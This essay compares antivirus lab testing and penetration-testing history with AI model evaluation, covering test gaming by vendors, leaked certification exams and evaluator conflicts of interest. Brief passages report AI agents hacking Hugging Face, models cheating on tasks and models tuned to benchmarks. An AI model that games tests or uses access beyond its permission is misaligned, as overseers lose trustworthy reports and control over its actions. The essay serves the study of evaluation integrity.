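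Some technical measures can reduce the trust needed. A secure enclave can produce a signed record showing that a particular program ran, which would make it harder for an evaluator to invent a result. A custodian could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its secret items before testing anyone. When it later retired and published the items, anyone could check them against the fingerprint to confirm that the custodian had not swapped them after seeing the scores.

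Neither measure can show that the questions were sensible or that the grader marked the answers correctly. Questions that are too easy will make every model look capable, and a grader that misses harmful answers will make every model look safe. Until the questions become public, only people the custodian allows to see them can find such errors.

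## What happened when antivirus products were tested

Antivirus software tries to recognise and block viruses and other malicious programs, known as malware. Buyers can't easily judge how well it works, because a product that has missed a virus looks the same as one that had nothing to find. Specialist laboratories have tested these products since the 1990s and have faced test sets that vendors already knew, products tuned to the tests, and lawsuits over who controls the testing.

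### How a test works and who pays for it

A laboratory first collects samples of malware. Marx and Dessmann (2007) write in *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* that their laboratory, AV-TEST in Germany, gets samples from infected companies, antivirus vendors, other testers and "honeypots", which are computers set up to attract attacks. The laboratory then checks that the samples work and installs each product, usually with its default settings because few users change them.

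In a static test, the product scans a folder of files. In a dynamic test, the laboratory exposes a computer to live malware, for example by trying to run the malware. *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), a guide from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), describes dynamic tests as more realistic. In a retrospective test, testers stop updating a product for a while and then try it on malware that appeared in the meantime, to measure how well it handles threats its makers had not seen.

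The laboratory counts how many samples each product blocks and how many false alarms it raises on harmless files. AV-Comparatives' *Details about the discovered False Alarms* (2015) treats false alarms as a measure of reliability. If they weren't counted, a product that blocked every file would get a perfect score. Products that do well receive an award, which vendors can use in their advertising.

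Antivirus tests have been funded in several ways. Marx and Dessmann wrote that vendors were paying for tests based on samples that the industry had mostly supplied. Austria partly funded the test described in AV-Comparatives' *Whole-Product Dynamic "Real-World" Protection Test* (2015), which the laboratory ran with the University of Innsbruck. NSS Labs, an American laboratory, charged readers, and CyberScoop reported that a subscription to its full results could cost more than $12,000. Charging readers made NSS less dependent on vendors but did not end that dependence. NSS also ran confidential tests for vendors, and vendors were among the buyers of its public reports, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2019).

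### The WildList

In 1993 the researcher Joe Wells started the WildList, a list of viruses that were infecting real computers, unlike the thousands that existed only in collections. Volunteers, mostly from antivirus companies, sent in samples, and a virus made the main list if at least two of them reported it. Laboratories soon based their awards on the list. The magazine Virus Bulletin gave its VB100 award to products that detected every sample of the listed viruses without a false alarm.

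Bontchev argued in *The WildList—Still Useful?* (1999) that the list had become too easy a test for antivirus products. It held two or three hundred of the more than 43,000 known viruses, and most products scored close to 100%. He wrote that a product that failed was clearly bad, but that passing only made a product worth considering.

The list was also incomplete, because users rarely reported a virus that their software had removed without trouble. One vendor, Alan Solomon, showed this by releasing a version of his product that could no longer remove an old virus called Cascade, which people thought was extinct. Many reports of it followed. Another virus sent files from the computers it infected to Bontchev's employer. The company received several hundred thousand of these files, from tens of thousands of computers by Bontchev's estimate, but only two reports with the sample that the WildList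 required.

By 2007 criminals had mostly moved from viruses to Trojan horses, programs that steal passwords or bank details but do not copy themselves. The WildList excluded Trojans. It gained about 20 entries a month that year, while AV-TEST received about 225,000 new malicious files a month. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since many of those files were variants of the same program. Marx and Dessmann found that only 11 of the list's 84 reporters had reported anything in May 2007. Each list came out about 40 days late, and some testers then waited three months to let vendors catch up.

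Marx and Dessmann pointed out that the WildList's owner sold certifications, so it earned more when products passed easily. They also suggested that vendors might avoid reporting malware their own products missed, though they called this speculation. Bontchev had described a case that fits this suggestion, in which hundreds of sites had a virus called ColdApe but no vendor had reported it to the WildList. Marx and Dessmann ran a competing laboratory, but anyone could check most of their figures against the published lists.

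Abrams (2007), in *AV industry commments on anti-malware testing*, reported that industry participants at a May 2007 workshop in Reykjavik agreed almost unanimously that the WildList no longer measured how well a product protected its users. AV-Comparatives recalled that most of the vendors' technical staff there admitted liking the list because the tests were easy to pass and good for marketing. Hawes (2008), in *A commitment to quality and reliability*, defended Virus Bulletin's award as a regular check of a vendor's competence, which never required a list of all malware.

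In one round on Windows Vista, 17 of 37 products missed the VB100 award, including products from McAfee, Sophos and Trend Micro, according to eWeek. An all-or-nothing award can depend on luck even when the test is easy, so this does not show that nearly half the products were poor. If a product has a 99.8% chance of detecting each of 300 samples, and its misses are independent, it will detect all 300 only about 55% of the time. Trend Micro later withdrew from the VB100, complaining that it tested only pattern matching and ignored newer kinds of protection. Most of the main laboratories went on to supplement or replace the WildList with dynamic tests, according to Harley, a researcher at the antivirus company ESET.

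### The viruses made for Consumer Reports

In August 2006 the American product-testing publication Consumer Reports announced that it had tested 12 antivirus products against 5,500 new variants of known viruses, which the consultancy Independent Security Evaluators had made for the test. Evon Beckford, of the publisher, told InternetNews in *AV Vendors Flip Over CU's 'Dummy Viruses'* that the test imitated inexperienced virus writers, who usually modify an existing virus.

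The antivirus industry was furious that Consumer Reports had created new virus variants for its tests. Staff at McAfee and Kaspersky warned against adding to the world's viruses, and McAfee's Igor Muttik feared that the new ones could leak. In *Respecting the testing*, Hawes (2006) wrote that creating viruses was never justified and that Consumer Reports had damaged its credibility as surely as if it had committed a crime. He also complained that nobody outside knew how the testers had made or checked the variants. Joe Wells made a similar point in Sunbelt Blog's *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing*, and wanted a second tester to verify the samples. If some variants didn't work, a product could lose marks for ignoring harmless files.

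Consumer Reports was right that antivirus products were weak against unknown malware. AV-Comparatives had found that most products caught about 98% of known malware, but the best caught only 58% of unknown malware. This finding also supports Hawes's argument that retrospective tests could measure the weakness without anyone writing a virus. Seltzer (2006), in *Ethics and Virus Testing*, had run such a test and noted that freezing a product's updates for longer gives the tester more new malware to work with, but the result then describes an older version of the product.

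Seltzer thought the fear of leaks was an overreaction because there was no infamous case of test malware escaping. But Bontchev had described an accident in 1999. Someone at a large American company downloaded a virus to test antivirus products and accidentally released it, infecting 3,500 of the company's workstations. The virus came from a website and the person was probably not a professional tester, so the accident is a better argument for careful handling than for a ban on making new samples.

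### Qihoo and Tencent

On April 30, 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin jointly withdrew all the awards they had given the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 that year. Qihoo's product contained several detection engines. Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes the laboratories' finding that every version Qihoo submitted had Bitdefender's engine turned on and Qihoo's own turned off. In Qihoo's main markets, the default was Qihoo's engine on and Bitdefender's off, which the laboratories said gave customers considerably less protection.

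Qihoo denied cheating. It told the South China Morning Post that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the software, and that the tests reflected the habits of Western users (*Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*). The laboratories said Qihoo had admitted the difference only after several requests. They had also found the test configuration in versions on apparently public parts of Qihoo's websites, so downloading the product from there would not have exposed the problem. Qihoo stopped taking part in the tests.

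Qihoo accused two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of doing the same. The laboratories found markers in both companies' products that named several test laboratories, but at first concluded that neither product had gained an advantage. Within days they withdrew Tencent's 2015 awards for a different reason. The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) reported that all of Tencent's recent public versions had been tuned for the tests, rather than just a special version sent to the laboratories.

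AV-TEST measures how much an antivirus product slows down other programs. Its chief executive, Andreas Marx, told iTnews that the laboratory became suspicious when Tencent's results improved sharply from one month to the next (*Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*). It found that the product had a list of the names of programs used in the test, such as "AcroRd32.exe", and skipped its checks on any program with one of those names. Tencent updated the list when AV-TEST changed the programs, but the product's performance dropped when AV-TEST renamed them. The list gave customers little benefit and exposed them to a risk, because malware with one of those names might also have escaped the checks.

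Hawes, by then Virus Bulletin's chief of operations, told The Register that it was very hard to keep a test secret, because Tencent's software sent data from users' computers back to the company. The software had presumably sent data from the laboratories' test machines too.

### NSS Labs and CrowdStrike

In April 2016 the security company CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to test its Falcon product privately. CrowdStrike disputed the results, complaining among other things that legitimate programs such as Skype had been identified as malicious. NSS then tested Falcon for a public report, using a copy it had obtained through another company. CrowdStrike's licence terms banned competitive analysis, and on February 10, 2017, it asked a court to stop NSS from publishing.

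Three days later, the court refused to block the report, and NSS published it the next day. The judge found, in the US District Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum* (2017), that CrowdStrike was unlikely to win and that the public had a strong interest in information about products on the market. NSS's business would be at risk if any vendor that disliked its methods could block a report. CrowdStrike could rebut mistakes in public, and the judge thought readers would benefit from the exchange.

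The report did contain serious mistakes. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reported that NSS retracted the result and apologised when the companies settled in May 2019. NSS admitted that the test was incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon with its prevention features turned on. The terms of the settlement are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much NSS was persuaded by evidence and how much it wanted to end an expensive dispute. The retraction came more than two years after publication, when few buyers would still have been choosing between the products in the report.

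### AMTSO's standard

AMTSO was founded in 2008 and includes both vendors and testers. Its members adopted a testing standard in May 2018. *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* (Jacob, 2017) describes several earlier controversies over published tests. A laboratory that wants to comply can choose its own methods, but it must write a test plan with those methods and a schedule, notify the vendors before the test begins, and give them a chance to comment. It must also disclose how it funded the test. AMTSO publishes official comments from vendors that choose to participate and reviews comments from the other vendors in the test.

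AMTSO then checks whether the laboratory complied. In one early review, AMTSO found that a ranking chart could mislead readers because it showed a red arrow beside a vendor that the laboratory had not tested.

The standard could serve as a check on bad tests. If CrowdStrike had been able to review the 2017 test's setup, it could have pointed out that Falcon's prevention features were off. NSS saw the standard as a way for vendors to control their testers. In September 2018 it sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under antitrust law. It argued that advance notice let vendors prepare their products for the test, and that the vendors had agreed to boycott laboratories that didn't follow the standard. According to the complaint, a Symantec employee had told AMTSO's members that his company would not deal with such laboratories. AMTSO denied all the claims.

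AMTSO conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. It asked the court to apply a law that protects standards bodies from some antitrust claims. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) objected that the law covers only bodies that balance the interests of different groups. The department noted that even a rule requiring 70% of the vote offers little protection if one group holds most of the votes.

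In August 2019 the court dismissed the suit but allowed NSS to amend it. The standard was voluntary, AMTSO did not hire testers, and ESET had voted against the standard. The court did not decide whether AMTSO was balanced enough for the legal protection, according to Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, an account by AMTSO's lawyers. NSS filed a new complaint in October and dropped the case on December 3, keeping the right to sue again. No court heard evidence on whether the vendors had organised a boycott.

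Both readings are partly right, and which one fits a test depends on what the vendors learn in advance. Telling vendors how their products will be configured helps them prevent mistakes like the one in NSS's report. A laboratory can do this without revealing the samples or the names of the test programs, which would let vendors cheat, as Tencent did without any formal notice. The standard has outlasted the lawsuit, and laboratories including Virus Bulletin and AV-TEST were running tests under it in early 2024.

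### Which lessons carry over to AI

Some of this applies directly to AI evaluation. A shared safety test that nearly every model passes may still expose a careless developer, but it can't show which model is safest. Evaluators should also count refusals of harmless requests, the AI equivalent of false alarms, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

AMTSO's rules on comments could also improve AI evaluation. A vendor can object to a test plan or a result, but the standard gives it no veto over publication. By contrast, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review of its August 2026 risk report. A published reply would let a developer correct an evaluator's mistakes without letting it suppress the findings.

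Other practices depend on the supply of malware. Criminals write new samples every day, so testers can replace old ones and usually don't need to make their own. AI evaluators have few real cases of a model helping someone build a biological weapon, for example, so they have to write most of their dangerous scenarios themselves. They therefore can't adopt the antivirus industry's rule against creating threats, but they can handle the material carefully and have a second tester check it, as that industry insists. Jailbreaks are the closest equivalent to malware, because users keep inventing new ones and posting them online.

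Retrospective testing is easier to copy. Evaluators can give a model questions written after its training ended, provided it can't look up the answers. The drawback Seltzer described also applies to AI, because a developer may have replaced the model by the time there are enough new questions.

The biggest difference is that anyone can buy an antivirus product, keep a copy and compare it with the one the laboratory tested. Open-weight AI models allow this too, but most leading models run only on the developer's servers, where the developer can change the model, its instructions or its safeguards without changing its name. An evaluator can put the same questions to the test version and to an ordinary paid account, but a model's answers vary between runs, so detecting a small difference would take many questions. NSS could test Falcon against CrowdStrike's wishes because another company had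 a copy, but an unreleased AI model is not on sale, so an evaluator needs the developer's permission.

AV-TEST caught Tencent by renaming the test programs. Checking that the tested product matched the one on sale would not have exposed it. AI evaluators can make similar changes, by rewording their questions or altering the details of a scenario, to see whether the score falls. But AV-TEST could also find the names of its programs in Tencent's software. A model that its developer has tuned to a test contains no such list, so evaluators would usually have to infer the tuning from the model's behaviour.

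## What happened with penetration-testing tools and testers

In penetration testing, a client hires people to break into its computer systems and report how they did it. The testers need much the same software as criminals, and the client has to trust the testers with its weaknesses. The security industry has therefore argued for three decades about who should have the tools and how to recognise a competent tester.

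Before a test begins, the client and the testers agree on rules of engagement, such as which systems the testers may attack and which methods they may use. Without the client's permission, the same work would be a crime in most countries. The testers then look for weaknesses and often combine several minor ones. For example, they might guess an employee's password, find a server that nobody has updated, and use it to reach the customer database. Afterward, they write a report that describes their route, ranks the weaknesses by severity and recommends fixes.

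A successful break-in is more informative than a failed one. Brundage and colleagues point out that if testers get in easily, attackers of similar skill probably could too. A government's hackers might still succeed where the testers fail.

### SATAN and Metasploit

In 1993 the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote a paper on how people break into computers, so that administrators could try the same methods on their own systems. In April 1995 they released SATAN, a free program that searched a network for common weaknesses. Their announcement, *What SATAN Is* (1995), explains that the program reported problems without exploiting them and gave a tutorial on each one, including how to fix it.

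Many people expected a disaster. On the day of the release, The Independent reported that the program would give malicious hackers enormous power, and quoted an industry newspaper that had compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Two days later, when there was still little evidence, Christopher Klaus, whose company sold a rival scanner, joked on a security mailing list that the internet had survived. Leo Bicknell replied that the fears were hype but that Klaus's reasoning was wrong.

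In *Dan Farmer*, an interview ten years later, Grimes (2005) credited SATAN with making administrators think about how hackers could get in, which few had done before. This is plausible, but it is a journalist's judgement, and nobody seems to have counted the attacks that SATAN enabled or prevented.

Metasploit, which the programmer H. D. Moore released in 2003, went further than SATAN by including working attacks. Testers can use these attacks to prove that a weakness is exploitable instead of just reporting that it exists, but criminals can use them too. The security company Rapid7 now owns Metasploit and still gives it away, while also selling a version with more automation and support.

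### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, a commercial product dating from 2012, imitates an attacker who is already inside a network. The tester installs a small program on one of the client's machines and runs a command-and-control server that sends it instructions.

Criminals got hold of Cobalt Strike anyway, using "cracked" copies with the licence checks removed, and its source code also leaked. The UK's National Crime Agency has linked illicit copies to investigations of Ryuk, Trickbot and Conti, three of the best-known strains of ransomware and other malware.

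The licence rules may have been a greater obstacle to some defenders. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) includes a complaint that Cobalt Strike's previous owner had restricted sales to security vendors. If so, criminals were using the software while some of the companies trying to detect it could not buy it.

Fortra, which bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, began a campaign against the illicit copies with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organisations share threat information. They announced legal and technical action in April 2023 in Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). Police forces joined in June 2024 with a week of raids on servers. They flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries, and 593 of these (86%) were offline by the end of the week, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates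 Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024).

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years (The Record, *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*). Fortra has an interest in saying so, but more recent figures from Spamhaus (2026), which tracks servers that control infected computers, also show a steep fall.

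| Servers detected | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike (commercial) | 3,451 | 1,110 | −68% |
| Sliver (open source) | 1,904 | 3,008 | +58% |
| Havoc (open source) | 515 | 357 | −31% |
| All control servers | 21,425 | 14,952 | −30% |

Some criminals may have switched to Sliver, a free testing tool that is now the most common program on Spamhaus's list. But Sliver gained 1,104 servers while Cobalt Strike lost 2,341, so switching could explain less than half of Cobalt Strike's decline. Detections of the three tools together fell by 24%, slightly less than control servers overall, so testing tools' share of the 20 most common programs rose from 33.7% to 38.6%.

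It is unclear how much of this the crackdown achieved. Spamhaus leaves open whether enforcement or a change of tactics caused the fall. Cobalt Strike was still first on Spamhaus's list in late 2025, months after Fortra announced the 80% reduction, which casts some doubt on Fortra's account. Even if the campaign worked, it would be hard to repeat against Sliver, because it relied on Fortra's right to take legal action against people who copy its software without a licence, and anyone may copy Sliver.

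### How often criminals use testing tools

The security company Recorded Future has published counts of control servers since at least 2020. That year it found more than 10,000, of which 1,441 ran Cobalt Strike and 1,122 ran Metasploit, together about a quarter of the total, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. The true share may have been higher, because the Cobalt Strike figure in Recorded Future's *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020* excludes copies that had been altered to avoid detection.

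Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), which counts differently, found that more than half of servers running offensive security tools ran Cobalt Strike, down from about two-thirds in 2024, and over 10% ran Metasploit. Cobalt Strike's share fell partly because Recorded Future tracked more tools. The company believes most of these tools have both legitimate and malicious users, so some of the servers it counted may have belonged to authorised testers.

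These counts show that criminals often use testing tools, but they don't measure the tools' marginal uplift, meaning how many attacks would have failed without them. Criminals have plenty of alternatives. Remote access trojans, which let an attacker control someone else's computer, are the largest group on Spamhaus's list, at 46.1%, and some of them are also free or cheap.

### The dispute over releasing attack tools

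The argument resumed in December 2019, when Andrew Thompson, a security professional, wrote that there was "no viable justification" for publishing offensive tools openly on the internet. He did not object to the tools themselves, and in a passage quoted in Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, he accepts that they help testers improve security.

scriptjunkie (2019), in *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, lists the main arguments. Critics of open release say that it gives attackers free tools which they can throw away after use and which are hard to trace back to them. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, adds the critics' point that defenders lose a chance to make attackers pay for their own development.

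Supporters reply that public tools find real weaknesses and let people without money or connections learn the trade. They also doubt that a voluntary restriction would work, because most people who publish code believe in sharing it. Miessler quotes another researcher, Amit Serper, who argued that if advanced attackers could not use a public tool, they would build something unknown instead. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a reply to Thompson, criticizes him for offering hardly any solutions and compares his position to earlier attempts to restrict encryption and the disclosure of software flaws.

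Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* defends public hacking tools because outsiders can use them to check a company's claims. A hacker who breaks into a product disproves the claim that it is secure. Others defend open AI evaluation tools for much the same reason.

Thompson and Serper could both be right, but about different attackers. As Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" implies, restricting a tool could hinder a small criminal group even if a government's hackers wrote their own. But the example of Cobalt Strike suggests that this effect may not last, because once one person has cracked or leaked a restricted tool, others can copy it.

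Litvak also found a way for defenders to benefit from public code. He mapped which open tools attackers had used and wrote detection rules that match the tools' code inside malware. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*, his company searched for programs containing one public library and found tools belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Few antivirus products had recognised these samples, so the public code helped defenders only once somebody searched for it. An AI developer could benefit from published jailbreaks in the same way, by searching its users' requests for them.

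### How testers and assessors qualify

A client usually can't tell from a clean report whether its systems are secure or the tester was incompetent. Several schemes therefore vouch for testers in advance.

CREST is a UK-based non-profit founded around 2006. It accredits companies after reviewing, among other things, their working methods and how they protect clients' data, and it certifies individuals through exams. Member companies agree to a code of conduct, and CREST can expel them for serious breaches.

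Under the CHECK scheme, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves companies to test public-sector and other important systems. Approved companies need qualified team leaders to run the tests, and the testers need security clearance. A company that loses its last team leader can't operate as before until it finds another, so its status depends partly on particular employees.

The payment-card industry's Qualified Security Assessors are closer to auditors than to penetration testers. They check whether shops and payment companies comply with the industry's security standard, which requires regular penetration tests. The card companies' standards council approves the assessing firms and trains and examines their staff, who have to requalify regularly. If the council finds a firm's reports inadequate, it can put the firm into remediation, a period of supervised improvement that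 it discloses on its public list, and it can eventually withdraw approval.

### The leaked CREST exams

In August 2020, documents carrying the name of NCC Group, a large British security company and CREST member, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. *NCC Group's internal training data*, published in Computing, reported that some were in a folder marked "cheatsheets", and that another account had posted CREST's multiple-choice questions with answers. Candidates who had seen the answers could pass exams meant to identify competent testers without being competent, just as an AI model can score well on a benchmark because its training data included the answers.

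CREST considered the leaked material out of date but updated the exams as a precaution. It appointed an investigator from outside the security industry, who interviewed 22 people in confidence and reviewed about 400 files, 25 of which gave cause for concern. CREST concluded that NCC Group employees and candidates had twice broken its code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements between 2012 and 2014. One employee had improperly discussed the exams, and another person had made notes based on them. The Daily Swig's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* reports that nobody established who posted the files.

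CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as the employer. It imposed new security and training requirements but did not expel the company, because the breaches did not meet its threshold for expulsion. NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements and stressed that the inquiry had found no evidence that the company knew about the breaches or that any candidate had gained an unfair advantage. But the breaches were at least six years old when the files came to light, and a small improvement in a few people's marks would have been hard to detect.

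CREST's independence was also in question. Its chair was a director at NCC Group, though he stepped aside from the inquiry. In *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, Muncaster quotes CREST's president, Ian Glover, who pointed out that every member pays the same fee, so large companies have no extra financial influence. But the panel that considered the investigator's report and made recommendations consisted of NCC Group's industry peers, elected by CREST's members. They knew the work well, but they were judging a competitor, and the outcome might set a precedent for their own companies.

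In May 2021 CREST announced that it would not publish the investigator's full report because it contained information given in confidence. Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) describes the anger this caused. That August CREST issued a final statement and its own report, so outsiders could read its conclusions but not all the evidence behind them. Muncaster also quotes the consultant Brian Honan, who wanted ways to hold certification bodies accountable as well as testers. SANS, another certification body, suggested that reputable outside boards should accredit and regularly audit such bodies.

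AI evaluators could copy a partial defence against cheating from CREST's exams. CREST (2022) tells candidates that it constantly revises its simulated-attack exams and that many answers are random codes, different for each candidate. An evaluator could likewise create a new secret string for each run of an AI hacking test. A model would then gain nothing from having memorised an old string, though it would still benefit from having memorised the method of attack.

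### The banks that sued Trustwave

A client that relies on a bad assessment may be able to sue the assessor under their contract. Suing is harder for those who never hired the assessor, as two American banks found after thieves stole 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013.

Two months before Target's data breach, Trustwave, one of the largest payment-card assessors, told the company that it met the industry's standard, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*. After the breach, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank had to cancel and replace customers' cards. On March 24, 2014, the banks sued Target and Trustwave for negligence, seeking at least $5 million. They also alleged that Trustwave had been monitoring Target's systems.

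Both banks dropped the case within about a week. American Banker's *Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target* reported that Trustwave's chief executive wrote to customers that the company had nothing to do with the breach and had not provided data security services to Target. Trustmark withdrew first, and Green Bank followed on March 31. Neither bank gave a reason, and both kept the right to sue again.

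No court therefore decided whether Trustwave had done its work badly or owed the banks anything. Digital Transactions described the suit as a rare attempt to hold a payment-card assessor liable. The banks could still hope to recover their losses from Target, which already faced about 100 lawsuits over the breach. A finding of compliance covers one standard at one time, so an honest assessor can certify a company that criminals break into two months later. Most readers of an AI audit will be in the banks' position, relying on work that somebody else commissioned.

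### Coordinated disclosure and safe harbours

Many people who find security flaws have no client. Under coordinated disclosure, they report a flaw privately to the company that can fix it and agree on a date for publication, often up to 90 days later. This gives the company time to protect its users, while the deadline stops it from ignoring the problem. Some companies also pay for reports through "bug bounty" programmes.

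A person who probes a company's systems without being hired to do so risks a lawsuit or prosecution. Many companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow their testing rules. The promise binds only that company, so testers also depend on the law. In 2022 the US Department of Justice instructed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The main international treaty on cybercrime requires countries to outlaw distributing programs designed mainly for crime, but exempts tools meant for authorised testing.

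AI has fewer established procedures for disclosing flaws. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, a former penetration tester then at Google DeepMind, said that penetration testing had rules about whom to tell and when. For AI flaws, he said, his procedure was basically to write a paper and put it online. If a flaw affects a model that hundreds of other companies build on, it isn't obvious whether he should tell only the developer or all of those companies as well.

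Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for AI, with a fuller description of what each model is for, automatic checks of reported flaws, and an adjudication process. Adjudication matters because an AI developer may deny that a biased or offensive answer is a flaw, while few software companies would deny that a stolen password file is a problem. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council noted that existing protections for security research may not cover tests for bias or harmful answers, and wanted the law to protect such tests explicitly.

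Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for AI testers who disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. These would protect testers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts, since a developer can otherwise end a test of its hosted model by suspending the user. Developers could promise this protection without waiting for a new law. In a dispute, testers would have to show that they had followed the rules.

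Brundage and colleagues would also consider protecting hired auditors, who have much less money than the companies they audit. An auditor paid $1 million to review a model might sensibly refuse the job if it sees a one-in-1,000 chance of later owing $1 billion in damages, because the expected damages equal the entire fee. The riskiest models could then be the hardest to get audited.

But protecting auditors could leave injured people with no one to sue, if the law excused the auditor and the developer escaped liability by pointing to a favourable audit. Brundage and colleagues call this a liability gap and warn against creating one. The danger depends on whom a safe harbour protects and from what. A promise not to sue a volunteer who reports a jailbreak leaves the developer as liable as before. A gap arises only if the law also excuses the developer, or if the developer can't pay. A narrower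 rule could protect auditors from developers who sue over an unwelcome finding, while still letting people sue an auditor whose carelessness harmed them.

### How far the comparison goes

Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the AI evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, accepted at the workshop that the AI field could learn from penetration testing's legal protections. But she argued that evaluating AI is more complex than testing software, because AI models behave probabilistically and it is hard to identify exactly what harm they cause and how. This also makes the harm hard to prevent.

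Checking a repair illustrates her point. A penetration tester who has broken in through an outdated program can often repeat the same steps after the client updates it and see that they no longer work. Suppose an AI model gives a dangerous answer in 3% of attempts. The developer retrains it, and the tester makes 100 more attempts without getting a dangerous answer. This would happen about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100) even if the retraining had achieved nothing. The tester would need about 3,000 such attempts to be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Even at that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers.

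Others at the workshop saw less of a difference. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, thought that finding flaws in AI was very similar to finding them in software. Lauren McIlvenny, of a Carnegie Mellon team that responds to AI security incidents, agreed that AI flaws are more complex, but estimated that secure software development would have prevented about half of those she had seen. They disagree partly because they have different flaws in mind. An AI product includes ordinary software that stores data and connects the model to other systems, and penetration testers already know how to attack that software. Chowdhury's objection applies mainly to the model's own behaviour.

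The two kinds of testing also differ in who needs the results. A penetration tester's client can decide from the report that a repair is too expensive and accept the risk. That risk falls largely on the client, although the Target breach also hurt banks and shoppers. An AI developer that accepts a risk may be accepting it for people who have never used its product. Brundage and colleagues therefore think the findings should eventually become public, though they consider private testing useful because it gives companies time to fix problems.

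## Who pays AI evaluators and where their interests conflict

An AI developer would not bear all the harm from a dangerous model, and a favourable report helps it with customers and investors, so it may care more about a favourable report than an accurate one. It therefore matters who pays the evaluator and what else the evaluator wants from the developer. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while many people questioned the field's independence.

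### The market

Evaluators generally get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the mix varies among non-profits. METR takes no payment from developers for independent assessments, but it accepts free use of their models. It estimated that it used about $400,000 of free credits in its August 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The credits did not fund salaries, but METR would have needed a large grant to buy them.

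Transluce may accept payment for evaluations if it discloses the payment, though it had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 it received nothing from developers themselves, but 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These donations had no conditions attached, but the donors work for companies that Transluce might evaluate.

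Commercial testers include accounting and security firms, which know how to check a company's records and controls but may know little about AI models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that neither these firms nor the technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in who counts as qualified.

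A new joint product from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the insurance company AIUC tries to combine the two kinds of expertise. Desai writes that it pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants check how a company protects its systems and data, with AIUC's certification, AIUC-1. The package includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Companies usually show SOC 2 reports only to customers and others who agree to keep them confidential, so the public may learn that an agent has a certificate without learning which attacks the testers tried or how many succeeded.

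Gray Swan, a security start-up, discloses more. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website launched in early December 2026, has reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks. The company explains its methods, lets anyone reuse its charts and data, and promises to publish every result, but it keeps the test items private. Readers can learn that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, but they can't read the 25 scenarios and decide for themselves what counts as cheating.

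The tracker's front page links to an independence policy but gives no figures for Gray Swan's income from developers. An update on December 2 added results for a version of the model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If Cygnet is Gray Swan's own product, as the label suggests, the company is scoring it on its own private test.

Developers also buy testing companies. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, subject to closing conditions. Promptfoo makes a popular open-source tool for testing applications built on language models, and more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used its products. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reported an earlier valuation of $119 million.

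Promptfoo mostly helps businesses test their own products, so OpenAI did not buy an auditor when it acquired the company. But many customers use such tools to decide whether a model is safe enough to build on, and OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it sells models. OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version, whose code outsiders can check for changes that favour OpenAI's models. Anthropic, by contrast, gave its tool Petri to a non-profit.

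### How a conflict can change a finding

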